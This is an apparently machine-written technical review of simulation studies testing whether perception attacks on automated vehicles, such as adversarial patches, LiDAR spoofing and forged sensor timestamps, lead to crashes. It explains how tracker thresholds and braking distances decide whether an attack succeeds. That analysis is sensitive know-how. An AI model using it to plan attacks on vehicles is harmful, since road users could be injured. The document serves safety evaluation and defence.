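# Closed-loop simulation studies of whether perception attacks cause crashes

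## How a driving stack works and what a closed-loop simulation tests

A perception attack is a deliberate manipulation that makes an automated vehicle miss objects around it, detect objects that aren't there or misjudge where objects are. An attacker may stick a printed patch on a stop sign, fire laser pulses at the vehicle's distance sensor, or tamper with the network that carries sensor data inside the vehicle. Researchers often measure such attacks by how often the object detector gets an object wrong, but a wrong detection does not always cause a crash. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that a disturbance at the sensor matters only if it persists through the rest of the software and changes how the vehicle moves. Closed-loop simulation studies test this by running attacked perception through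 the driving software of a simulated vehicle and recording whether the vehicle collides, stops for no reason or drives on as usual.

### From sensor to brake

The driving stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data into steering and braking. Suppose a vehicle travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a car stopped in its lane. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured.

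The vehicle carries cameras and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 images per second and LiDARs 10 to 20 scans (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025, *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*). A camera detector, now usually a neural network, draws a box around the stopped car in the image and labels it "car". A LiDAR detector finds the points where laser pulses reflected off the car's rear and fits a three-dimensional box to them. The camera is better for identifying the object, and the LiDAR is better for measuring its distance.

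Fusion combines the two. Because the sensors run at different rates, the software must first work out which image belongs with which scan. Shahriar and colleagues describe a common rule: for each camera image $i$ with timestamp $t_C^{(i)}$, the fusion software picks the LiDAR scan whose timestamp lies closest,

$$j^{*}(i) = \arg\min_k \left| t_C^{(i)} - t_L^{(k)} \right|,$$

and accepts the pair if the gap is no larger than a fixed tolerance. The rule compares timestamps only and ignores what the image and the scan contain. In the fusion models that they study, one network then encodes both inputs into a common format, merges them and detects objects in the result. Other designs detect objects separately in each sensor's data and merge the two lists afterwards.

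Detection produces a new list of objects for each frame, and tracking links these lists over time. The tracker creates a record of the stopped car, called a track, after repeated detections and deletes it after repeated misses. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should appear next and corrects that prediction with the new detection. The track also includes the object's speed, which is missing from a single frame and is zero for the stopped car.

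Prediction extrapolates every track a few seconds into the future. This is difficult for a cyclist or a merging lorry, but the stopped car is forecast to stay where it is. Planning takes these forecasts, the map and the vehicle's own position, which a separate localization module estimates, and computes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Because the lane is blocked, the trajectory has to end behind the car. Stopping from speed $v$ within distance $d$ takes a deceleration of $v^2/2d$, so a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s that begins to brake 37.5 metres away needs 3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. The vehicle's minimum braking distance is $v^2/2a$ for a deceleration $a$, or 15 metres at an emergency deceleration of 7.5 m/s².

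Control turns the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. A typical speed controller compares planned and actual speed many times a second and adjusts the brake according to the difference. The vehicle slows, and the next camera image shows the stopped car from a little closer.

Some newer systems, called end-to-end, replace the whole chain with one neural network that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory. Zhang and colleagues leave these out of their survey.

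### Errors that an attack can cause

A removal attack prevents perception from detecting a real object, so the vehicle may hit it. In the example, the detector returns no box for the stopped car, and if that lasts long enough, the planner computes a trajectory through the car. A phantom is an object that perception reports where none exists. If the object list contains a stopped car when the lane is empty, the vehicle brakes. The danger is a needless stop or swerve, and a possible collision with traffic behind.

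Displacement keeps the object in the list but gives it the wrong position. If perception places the stopped car 10 metres farther away than it is, the vehicle starts braking too late. If it places the car one lane to the side, the vehicle may not brake at all.

When sensor data is delayed, the stack receives correct data that is out of date. If a LiDAR makes 10 scans per second and one scan arrives a full cycle late, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second has moved 1.5 metres in the meantime, so the old scan shows the stopped car 1.5 metres farther away than the current camera image does. An attacker can also get this effect by changing a timestamp, without holding the data back. Shahriar and colleagues give the example of a genuine LiDAR packet, captured at 163 milliseconds, that an attacker relabels as captured at 183, so that the pairing rule matches it with too late a camera frame.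 Unlike the other errors, delay affects the whole scene at once, and in the fusion model it can cause any of them: boxes that lag behind moving objects, ghost objects or missing objects.

How long an error lasts and how finely the attacker controls it matter as much as the type of error. Zhang and colleagues grade each error by precision (how closely the attacker can set its value), continuity (whether it affects one frame, several with gaps, or every frame) and intensity (whether it stands out from the errors perception makes without an attack). A detector that misses the stopped car in one frame out of ten has made a removal error, but a tracker will usually keep tracking the car through the missed frame.

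### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, researchers feed the stack recorded data, and its decisions don't affect the data that follows. In one recording, for example, a human driver might approach the stopped car and halt five metres behind it. The researchers alter the images so that the detector misses the car, then count the misses. They can also run the planner and log that it gave no command to brake. But the next frame still comes from a vehicle that is slowing down, because the human driver braked. The recording has no frame from a vehicle that is ten metres from the car and still travelling at 15 metres per second, which is the situation that determines the outcome.

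In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions determine what its sensors pick up next. If an attack hides the stopped car from 60 metres down to 30, and the tracker needs 0.3 seconds of good detections, the vehicle covers another 4.5 metres before the planner receives the obstacle. It then has 25.5 metres left and can stop by braking at 4.4 m/s², which is hard but manageable. If the attack instead lasts until 15 metres, only 10.5 metres remain, and the vehicle hits the car at about 8 m/s even when braking at 7.5 m/s². The detector fails for a long stretch in both cases, so whether the vehicle crashes depends on how the rest of the stack responds in the distance left.

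The vehicle's motion also affects detection. Many attacks work only at certain distances and angles, and the vehicle's speed determines how long it spends at each. A vehicle that brakes gently after a few scattered detections spends longer at middle distance, which gives the detector more frames in which to detect the object.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list two things a closed-loop test needs besides driving software: a model of the vehicle, including its braking and steering limits and the position of its sensors, and a model of the scenario, including the speed limit, the road layout, the traffic rules and the outcome the attacker wants. The test also needs a benign run, which repeats the scenario without the attack. Driving stacks sometimes brake for no reason or hit things even when no one is attacking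 them, and without a benign run these failures would be wrongly attributed to the attack.

### The stacks and the simulators

Three open-source stacks recur in this literature. One is Apollo, a full self-driving stack from the Chinese technology company Baidu. The early version 3.0 already had separate modules for perception, prediction, routing, planning and control. Apollo has gone through several generations, so a finding about it strictly applies only to the release that the researchers ran.

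Autoware, which the non-profit Autoware Foundation maintains, also covers the full chain. Its modules have fixed inputs and outputs, so a user can replace the object detector without changing tracking, planning or control. This is convenient for attacking one part and observing the others. Version 2.0, which the foundation announced on 2 November 2026, adds a planner trained on data, but according to Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the older rule-based stack is still the default. Autoware also offers an end-to-end model that maps six camera images to trajectories, but according to its *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the default launch files do not start it.

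The third stack, openpilot, is a driver-assistance system for production cars. It is Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, which means it steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. Studying openpilot therefore requires an assumption about when the driver steps in.

Researchers sometimes assemble a stack from separate components instead of running a complete product. Wang and colleagues combined a general-purpose tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner, the type of speed controller that openpilot uses and a standard steering controller. Such a stack is easier to run and understand than a complete product, but it lacks any safeguards that the complete product has in its other components.

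The simulators supply the road, the traffic, the physics and the artificial sensor data. LGSVL, or SVL for short, is a simulator that LG Electronics built on the Unity game engine, with ready-made connections to Apollo and Autoware. LG suspended active development on 1 January 2022. The source code is still public, but the last release, 2021.3, depends on an LG cloud service that the company promised to maintain only until mid-2022. A community project, *SORA SVL*, replaces that service with a local server. Wang and colleagues published their SVL experiments in 2023, and anyone repeating this kind of work now has to rely on an unmaintained program.

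Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced CARLA in 2017, and it is still in active development. Its current release, version 1.0, runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, simulates cameras, LiDAR and radar, and connects to Autoware without extra software. The company Guardstrike released a separate bridge for Apollo in November 2022. CARLA can also record a simulation and replay it exactly, which helps researchers examine an outcome or rerun the simulation with other sensors.

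AWSIM is an open-source Unity simulator for Autoware from the Japanese company TIER IV. TIER IV's *AWSIM concept* lists ray-traced LiDAR and simulated cameras among the simulator's features, and AWSIM exchanges the same messages with Autoware as a real vehicle would. According to Kutuk's *AWSIM*, an Autoware working group compared several simulators after SVL's suspension and chose AWSIM for a project on self-driving buses. The Autoware documentation still includes instructions for it.

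### Putting the attack into the simulation

In a rendered-sensor simulation, researchers place the attack in the virtual world, either by pasting the adversarial patch onto the back of the stopped car as a texture or by adding the false laser returns to the simulated point cloud. All of the stack's software then runs on the simulated sensor data, from detection to control, and the attack weakens or strengthens as the vehicle approaches without the researchers scripting the change. The simulator only approximates the physical side of the attack and the sensors: ink and paper, sunlight and glare, the optics of a real lens, the electronics of a real LiDAR, and the attacker's difficulty in aiming at a moving target. The detector may also behave differently on computer graphics than on the photographs it was trained on, even without an attack. A later section on simulator fidelity discusses how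 much these differences matter in practice.

Error injection skips rendering the attack and instead alters the output of perception to match effects that the researchers have measured elsewhere. To do this for stop signs, Wang and colleagues printed the attacked signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres away down to 4, and ran the detector on the footage to measure the detection rate in each distance range. In the simulator, they used the sign's true position as the detection and randomly discarded it with a probability equal to the attack's success rate at that distance, for example 60 percent if the attack had succeeded in 60 percent of frames.

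The method captures how real light and a real camera affect the detector, at least under the conditions of the filming. The simulation itself omits the sensors and the detector, and it also omits fusion if the error enters after fusion or the study uses a single sensor. Any detection that survives has the exact position from the simulator, whereas a real detector's box would jitter. Drawing a new random number for each frame also makes the misses independent of one another, but real misses probably come in runs because consecutive images look much alike. A tracker that easily follows an object through six scattered misses in ten frames may lose it after six in a row. Error injection also requires a point in the software where one module passes a list of objects to the next, which an end-to-end network lacks.

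The remaining method is to replay recorded data that contains the attack. Researchers may record a real sensor under a real attack, or alter an existing public dataset such as KITTI or nuScenes, both of which contain camera and LiDAR data from real drives. Detection, fusion and tracking run on real sensor data, and the planner can run as well. However, the controller has no vehicle to move, so braking has no effect, and other road users move as they did in the recording. Replay on its own is therefore an open-loop test. It can establish that a track vanished or that the planner issued a wrong command, but not that a collision followed.

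For this reason, studies often pair replay with simulation. Shahriar and colleagues used KITTI and nuScenes to measure how delayed data affected detectors and trackers, then ran the attack against Autoware in simulation to see what the vehicle did. Newer tools partly combine the two methods. CARLA now works with NuRec, NVIDIA software that reconstructs recorded drives as scenes in which a simulated vehicle can take its own path.

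## Measuring an attack by its errors or by its driving outcomes

Researchers can measure a perception attack by counting the attacked model's errors or by recording what the vehicle does. An attack that ranks high on one measure may rank low on the other, so it matters which measure a study reports and how the researchers calculate it.

### Errors of the attacked model

The component-level success rate is the share of frames or attempts in which the attack fools the targeted model alone. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the attack succeeds in frame $i$ and 0 if it fails. Over $N$ frames the rate is

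$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

An attack's success rate depends on which frames researchers count. A detector may miss a small, distant stop sign even without an attack, and counting those frames as successes makes the attack look stronger than it is. The rate also doesn't show where on the approach the errors occur. In the previous section's example, the vehicle could still stop after an attack that hid the stopped car from 60 metres down to 30. An attack that hides the car from 40 metres down to 10 may leave too little road to stop. Yet both attacks succeed in 60 percent of frames over an approach from 60 to 10 metres at constant speed. In the stop-sign simulations by Wang and colleagues, covered in a later section, published attacks that fooled the detector did not make the vehicle run the sign.

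Many detector studies report average precision instead. This score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of reported boxes that match a real object with the share of real objects that the detector finds. A false box lowers the score wherever it appears, even on a lawn beside the road.

### Outcomes for the whole vehicle

The simplest system-level measures are fractions of runs. If the vehicle collides in $k_{\text{col}}$ of $N$ runs, the collision rate is $k_{\text{col}}/N$. The violation rate is the fraction of runs in which the vehicle breaks a given traffic rule, for example by driving past a stop sign. Among runs with a passable road, the needless-stop rate is the fraction in which the vehicle stops or stalls.

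A collision rate makes no distinction between stopping ten centimetres from the car ahead and stopping ten metres from it. Time-to-collision does. For a vehicle with speed $v_e$ at distance $d$ behind an object that moves in the same direction at speed $v_o$,

$$\mathrm{TTC}(t) = \frac{d(t)}{v_e(t)-v_o(t)} \quad \text{while } v_e > v_o ,$$

and the usual figure is the minimum over the run. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, count encounters in which this minimum falls below 1.5 seconds. Such a threshold also catches ordinary driving. A vehicle that brakes at a constant 3 m/s² and stops two metres behind a stationary car passes through a minimum of about 1.15 seconds, so a count of near misses means little without a benign run beside it.

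Studies that use the CARLA simulator often combine several outcomes in one driving score. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, give the formulas. Route completion is the percentage of the planned distance $l_R$ that the vehicle covers before it gets stuck or runs out of time, $R = 100\, l_A/l_R$. The infraction penalty starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor with every infraction,

$$P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

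where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The factor $p_j$ is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. The driving score is $R \times P$, averaged over the routes if there are several. A vehicle that finishes its route but hits one car and runs one red light scores $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 42$. A vehicle that drives faultlessly and stalls after 42 percent of the route gets the same score.

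Sahu and colleagues attacked the cameras of Transfuser, an end-to-end driving network, on a 1,130-metre route. When they blurred every frame to imitate an acoustic attack on the camera's stabiliser, the vehicle had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and scored 0.13. When they imitated strong electromagnetic interference in every frame, the vehicle travelled only about three metres, committed no infractions and scored 0.26.

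Route completion alone is no better as a measure. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested several image attacks on SimLingo, a driving network built on a vision-language model. Their open-loop "success rate" is based on driving outcomes, not detection errors, and counts an attack as successful if it leads to a collision, a departure from the road or too large a deviation from the lane. By that measure a colour-shifting attack called NCF was the weakest, with 32 percent in daytime scenes and 25 percent at night. In closed-loop simulation over ten routes, the vehicle under NCF stalled on every route and hit nothing. Route completion fell to zero, so by that measure NCF looked the most destructive. FGSM, a much older and cruder attack, left route completion at 42 percent but led to an average of 2.7 collisions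 per route.

### The 2021 study of driving safety

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2021) measured detection loss and driving safety for the same attacks. The researchers manipulated the camera images in 600 scenes from the KITTI dataset. A stereo-camera detector, either Stereo R-CNN or DSGN, then passed its bounding boxes to a planner, which looked for a path to a goal 15 metres away, straight ahead or in the lane to the left or right. The researchers checked each path for collisions. The planner makes one plan per scene and no vehicle moves, so the test is open loop.

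The study separates failure to plan from planning a collision. Out of $N$ scenes, the planner finds a path in $k_{\text{plan}}$, and $k_{\text{col}}$ of those paths lead to a collision. The planning success rate, collision rate and safe driving rate are

$$m_{\text{suc}} = \frac{k_{\text{plan}}}{N}, \qquad m_{\text{col}} = \frac{k_{\text{col}}}{k_{\text{plan}}}, \qquad m_{\text{safe}} = \frac{k_{\text{plan}} - k_{\text{col}}}{N} = m_{\text{suc}}\,(1 - m_{\text{col}}).$$

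A perturbation attack changes every pixel by an amount too small to see, while a patch attack changes only a small disc of the image. The researchers trained this patch to make the detector detect objects that don't exist. They placed it either anywhere in the image or, in a targeted version, in the vehicle's planned direction of travel.

Even the weakest perturbation setting cut DSGN's average precision on easy objects from 70.9 to 22.0, and two more iterations brought it almost to zero. Yet after four iterations at the same strength, the safe driving rate for keeping the lane was 95.8 percent, the same as without an attack. By contrast, a randomly placed patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's average precision on easy objects only from 56.5 to 53.2, but the safe driving rate for keeping the lane fell from 95.3 to 80.1 percent. The targeted patch lowered that rate to 54.7 percent.

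| Attack on Stereo R-CNN | Planning success (%), left / straight / right | Collision rate (%), left / straight / right | Safe driving rate (%), left / straight / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 / 96.4 / 84.9 | 3.1 / 1.1 / 3.3 | 87.0 / 95.3 / 82.1 |
| Strongest perturbation | 84.6 / 90.6 / 82.4 | 6.4 / 3.5 / 11.3 | 79.2 / 87.4 / 73.0 |
| Random patch | 70.3 / 81.2 / 68.7 | 1.9 / 1.4 / 3.9 | 68.9 / 80.1 / 65.9 |
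| Targeted patch | 83.7 / 57.5 / 74.4 | 2.1 / 4.7 / 4.2 | 81.9 / 54.7 / 71.2 |

Attacks on Stereo R-CNN rank differently by lost detection precision than by safe driving rate. Perturbations reduced precision far more than the patches did, but the random patch lowered the safe driving rate more in all three manoeuvres, and the targeted patch did so in two. This reversal depends on counting a failed plan as unsafe. The strongest perturbation led to a higher collision rate than the random patch in every manoeuvre and than the targeted patch in both lane changes. The ranking does not reverse for DSGN, where the strongest perturbation lowered the safe driving rate more than either patch did, though by at most 3.3 percentage points.

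Zhang, Lou and colleagues conclude that detection precision and driving safety are decoupled. That is right about the size of the effects, but the drop in safety they measured comes mostly from failed planning. With the targeted patch and the vehicle keeping its lane, the safe driving rate fell by about 40 points, and collisions accounted for fewer than two of those points. A real vehicle whose planner finds no path might stop needlessly rather than crash, but a test without a moving vehicle can't establish which would happen. The collision rate can also mislead, because it covers only scenes where the planner found a path. The random patch made left lane changes harder to plan, yet their collision rate fell from 3.1 to 1.9 percent.

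The mismatch comes from where the false boxes appear. Perturbations produced many of them, but nearly all were at the roadside, away from the planned path. Some of the few boxes that a patch produced blocked the road. When the random patch was on the side of the intended manoeuvre, the safe driving rate for Stereo R-CNN was 74.4 percent, compared with 90.1 percent when the patch was elsewhere and 88.1 percent without an attack.

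### Whether offline error predicts driving quality

Open-loop tests require far fewer resources than closed-loop ones, so several groups have studied whether error on recorded data predicts how well a vehicle drives. They mostly studied networks that were not under attack.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a varied set of networks to steer from camera images. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it drive in CARLA. Steering error correlated only weakly with driving performance. Some networks with very low error drove catastrophically, while others drove well despite fairly high error.

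One explanation is that an average over frames takes no account of their order. Small errors that alternate between left and right make the vehicle wobble, but the same errors all in one direction take it off the road. Codevilla and colleagues therefore tried, among other measures, one that adds up the errors over $T$ steps before taking their size:

$$E_T = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\left|\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(a_{i+t}-\hat a_{i+t}\right)v_{i+t}\right| ,$$

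where $V$ is the set of recorded frames, $a$ the expert's steering angle, $\hat a$ the network's and $v$ the speed. Alternating errors cancel in the inner sum and one-sided errors accumulate. Some of the new measures correlated with driving quality more than 60 percent better than mean squared error did. Errors on images from cameras pointing to the sides were also more informative than errors on the forward view alone.

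Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on 36 longer routes with more kinds of infraction and found an even weaker correlation. They point out that recorded drives are almost entirely uneventful, so the average error is a poor measure of performance in the rare moments that matter. An error of the same size can also be harmless in one direction and cause a collision in the other, if a car is there. Weighting each error by the network's uncertainty raised the correlation by 13 percent over earlier measures. An attack makes the average error even less useful, since the attacker can choose one of those rare moments.

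*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) found that closed-loop tests of steering networks exposed many safety violations that offline tests had missed, but that large offline errors always led to severe violations. The results of such comparisons depend on the threshold for passing each test. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a network passed a scenario offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the vehicle stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

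The asymmetry probably doesn't extend to detectors. A steering network's output goes almost directly to the wheels, so a large error reaches them mostly uncorrected. A detector's output goes through tracking and planning first, and DSGN's average precision could fall almost to zero with little effect on the planned paths.

A compromise is to score each set of detections by its influence on a planner. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), people with no special training agreed with such a score significantly more often than with standard detection measures. The score depends on the planner, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) recommends testing the planner thoroughly first and comparing only scores that come from the same planner. Such a score is also still an open-loop measure.

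### What the benign run is for

Interfuser, the other end-to-end network that Sahu and colleagues tested, scored 74 without an attack. It drove too cautiously, making unnecessary stops, and ran out of time before the end of the route. It scored 100 in three of the nine settings with simulated electromagnetic interference, although interference is unlikely to improve driving. Sahu and colleagues note that a slight change in one control command can alter the rest of a run, including what other vehicles do, and that the simulator is somewhat random. They report only one result per setting, so some of the differences between settings may be chance.

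Gaber and colleagues had a related problem with crash totals. Their attacks falsify the messages that vehicles send each other about position, speed and road hazards, so they are not perception attacks, but the crashes are counted the same way. They simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. In the attack runs, 374 of these sent false messages, and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received. They ran the simulation once without attacks, once with each of nine groups of attacks, and once with all nine groups together.

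An attack can add some crashes and prevent others, because changing how some vehicles move changes which vehicles meet later. The total number of collisions can therefore stay the same even when some of them involve the attack. Gaber and colleagues counted a crash as linked to an attack if, at the moment of impact, either vehicle was following a speed command based on a falsified message. The benign run had 66 collisions. The run with all attacks together also had 66, but seven were linked to an attack. Flooding the network with messages gave 65 collisions, none of them linked. False acceleration reports gave 62, with three linked, and false heading reports gave 75, with none linked.

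False speed reports had the clearest effect, with 105 collisions, 17 of them linked. In one case, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 m/s. The vehicle behind accelerated from near standstill and hit it about two seconds later at 6.6 m/s.

Even this tracing does not prove causation, as Gaber and colleagues acknowledge, because a vehicle following a falsified command might have crashed anyway. It can also miss indirect effects. In one sequence, a false message made a vehicle move off, and its truthful report of that movement made another vehicle accelerate. If the second vehicle had crashed, its command would not have counted as linked to the attack. Near misses show some effects that collision totals miss. The benign run and the run with all attacks each had 66 collisions, but encounters below 1.5 seconds rose from 794 in the benign run to 859 in the run with all attacks.

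Every run used the same traffic and the same random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's chance events. This makes the runs easier to compare but doesn't show how much the benign total would vary with other seeds. If collisions were independent rare events, a total of 66 would typically vary by about 8, the square root of 66. By that rough standard, chance could plausibly explain the excess of nine for heading reports but is unlikely to explain the excess for speed reports.

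### How little ten runs can show

Without an attack, SimLingo finished all ten of the routes that Zeng and colleagues used and never collided. Suppose its true probability of a collision per run is $p$ and the runs are independent. The probability of $n$ runs without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

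For $n = 10$ this gives $1 - 0.741 = 0.259$, so ten runs without a crash are still compatible with a vehicle that crashes in a quarter of all runs. The bound is 9.5 percent with 30 runs and 3 percent with 100, and it takes 299 runs to get it below 1 percent. By the same arithmetic, ten crashes in ten attacked runs only establish a crash rate of at least 74 percent.

Comparing attacked runs with benign ones requires even more runs. Suppose a study records three crashes in ten attacked runs and none in ten benign ones. If the attack had no effect, all three crashes would still fall in the attacked group about one time in ten. Repeating a scenario with identical settings does not help if the simulation is repeatable, because every run gives the same result. The runs have to differ in starting speed, position, traffic or random seed, and the result then applies to the range of conditions sampled.

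### What a sound report must state

A paper should report the attack's success rate against the perception component by distance and define which frames count. It should count collisions, violations, needless stops and failures to plan separately, and state the number of runs and what varied between them. The benign runs should match the attacked runs in number and conditions, ideally pair by pair, and rates from small samples need a confidence bound. The paper should also state the version of the driving stack and where the error entered it. An invented example shows how short this can be: "The patch hid the car in 80 percent of frames between 40 and 15 metres. In 60 runs with different starting speeds, the vehicle hit the car 9 times and stopped needlessly 4 times. In the same 60 runs without the patch, it hit the car once and stopped needlessly 3 times."

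## How tracking, fusion and planning absorb or pass on errors

Detectors make mistakes even without an attack. They may miss a stopped car for a frame or two, or report a shadow as a pedestrian. The later modules of a driving stack therefore bridge short gaps and ignore brief false alarms, which also lets them absorb many attacks. Under some conditions, however, they turn a small detection error into a large planning error.

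### How a Kalman filter treats a missed or misplaced box

*Online Multi-Target Tracking for Maneuvering Vehicles in Dynamic Road Context* (2019) sets out a typical tracker. It describes each object by a state $x_t$, which contains the object's size, position, heading and rates of motion. The detector supplies a measurement $z_t$, which contains size, position and heading but no speed. Two equations connect them:

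$$x_t = F x_{t-1} + \omega_t, \qquad z_t = C x_t + \nu_t .$$

The matrix $F$ advances the object's state by one frame, assuming its velocity stays constant, and $C$ selects the part of the state that the detector can measure. The random terms $\omega_t$ and $\nu_t$ represent unexpected motion and detector error.

In every frame, the filter first predicts the new state from the last estimate, $\hat{x}_t = F\tilde{x}_{t-1}$. If a detection matches the track, the filter then corrects the prediction:

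$$\tilde{x}_t = \hat{x}_t + K_t\,(z_t - C\hat{x}_t).$$

The gain $K_t$ determines how far the estimate moves towards the detection. For a single coordinate it is $p/(p+r)$, where $p$ is the variance of the prediction and $r$ the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts a car 30 metres ahead, the detector places it at 31 metres, and the gain is 0.3. The new estimate is 30.3 metres, so one misplaced box shifts the track by 30% of the box's error.

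If no detection matches a track, the filter skips the correction and keeps the prediction. The tracker in *Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion and Object Tracking for Autonomous Racing* (2023) does this for race cars, so the planner continues to receive an object's predicted position, such as that of a stopped car, during a gap in detection. The prediction is accurate only if the track's velocity is accurate, and an attacker can exploit this dependence.

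### When a track starts and ends

A simple tracker creates a track after $H$ consecutive detections and deletes it after $R$ consecutive misses. A phantom must therefore appear in $H$ consecutive frames before the planner receives it, and an attack must hide an already tracked object for $R$ consecutive frames to delete its track. Wang and colleagues took their settings for $(H, R)$ from Apollo (4, 6), an earlier generation of Autoware (3, 5) and a research tracker (4, 40). At 20 frames per second and 35 mph, the vehicle travels 4.7 metres during six misses (0.3 seconds) and 31 metres during forty (two seconds).

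To make the vehicle hit an object or run a stop sign, a removal attack has to prevent the track from forming, or force its deletion and keep it from forming again, until the vehicle reaches its minimum braking distance. Wang and colleagues define the system-critical range as the distances between the farthest point at which the detector can normally detect the object and the minimum braking distance. They treat detections closer than the minimum braking distance as negligible. This is reasonable for a stop line, which the vehicle either crosses or doesn't, but in a collision a late detection still lowers the impact speed.

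The difficulty of deleting a track depends almost entirely on $R$. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) used a published recommendation of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and two seconds for $R$, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. They concluded that an attack that only erases an object's box needs a success rate above 98 percent (59 out of 60), which no attack had reached at the time.

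The 98 percent figure is a rule of thumb. If frames were independent, an attack with a success rate of 59/60 would succeed throughout a given run of 60 frames only about 36 percent of the time. With $R = 6$, a success rate of 89 percent would be enough to cause misses throughout a given run of six frames half the time. Jia and colleagues note that real systems tend to use smaller values of $R$ and $H$. The 98 percent figure also applies only to an object that already has a track. An attack that works from the moment the object comes into view has to break up the runs of hits that would start a track, which is easier.

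Not all trackers count consecutive frames. The tracker in *aUToTrack* (2019), built for a university self-driving competition, drops a new track after a single miss during a trial period and an established one only after five misses in a row. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires five matched detections and a minimum age of half a second before it confirms a track. Even if the detector makes no errors, this minimum delays confirmation by half a second, during which a vehicle at 35 mph covers 7.8 metres.

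In *Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the tracker confirms a track if it receives a set number of measurements within a window of frames, and deletes it if too few arrive. This rule allows a track to form despite scattered misses. If the detector succeeds half the time, seven frames have a 50 percent chance of containing at least four detections, but only a 16 percent chance of containing four in a row.

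Scattered misses can also cause a tracker to delete a track. The tracker in *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking via Fusion of mmWave Radar and Camera* (2024) deletes a track after 20 consecutive misses or when a score for how consistently the object has been visible falls below 60 percent. An attack that hid the object in every other frame would never cause 20 consecutive misses, but it would eventually push the score below 60 percent. The same attack can therefore fail against one tracker and succeed against another that uses the same detector.

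### A stop sign at 35 mph

Suppose a vehicle approaches a stop sign at 35 mph, or 15.65 m/s. The sign comes into view at 45 metres, the camera delivers 20 frames per second, and the tracker needs $H = 4$ consecutive detections. Wang and colleagues used two decelerations in their tests, 3.4 m/s² as a safe value and 6.0 m/s² as the maximum. The minimum braking distance is

$$\frac{15.65^2}{2 \times 6.0} \approx 20.4 \text{ m} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{15.65^2}{2 \times 3.4} \approx 36.0 \text{ m}.$$

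The vehicle moves 0.78 metres per frame. If it can brake at 6.0 m/s², it has 24.6 metres, or about 31 frames, to form a track. If it brakes at no more than 3.4 m/s², it has only 9.0 metres, or about 11 frames.

Let $p$ be the probability that the detector detects the sign in a given frame, and assume for now that frames are independent. Let $q_n$ be the probability that $n$ frames contain no run of $H$ detections. Then $q_n = 1$ for $n < H$, $q_H = 1 - p^H$, and for longer sequences

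$$q_n = q_{n-1} - (1-p)\,p^H q_{n-H-1}.$$

The subtracted term is the probability that the first complete run ends at frame $n$. This requires no complete run in the first $n-H-1$ frames, then a miss, then $H$ detections. For $p = 0.5$ and $H = 4$, the formula gives $q_{31} = 0.348$ and $q_{11} = 0.728$, so the track forms in time on 65 percent of approaches with hard braking and 27 percent with gentle braking.

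| Detection rate per frame | Track forms within 31 frames (6.0 m/s²) | Track forms within 11 frames (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 65% | 27% |
| 70% | 98% | 68% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 97% |

An attack that hides the sign in 30 percent of frames has the same component-level success rate however the vehicle brakes. It has almost no effect on a vehicle that brakes hard, but it prevents the track from forming in time in a third of approaches if the vehicle brakes gently.

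Once a track exists, it usually lasts. With a detection rate of 50 percent, it takes 30 frames on average to get the four detections in a row that create a track, but 126 frames to get the six misses in a row that delete it. The vehicle would have passed the sign by then, since 126 frames last more than six seconds. When deletion requires 40 misses in a row ($R = 40$), it would take thousands of years on average to happen by chance.

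The example leaves out computing time. If the stack takes 0.1 seconds to process a frame and start braking, the vehicle travels another 1.6 metres and loses two of its 31 or 11 frames.

### Why real frames are not independent

As the first section explained, real misses probably come in runs, because consecutive images look much alike. Hits cluster for the same reason.

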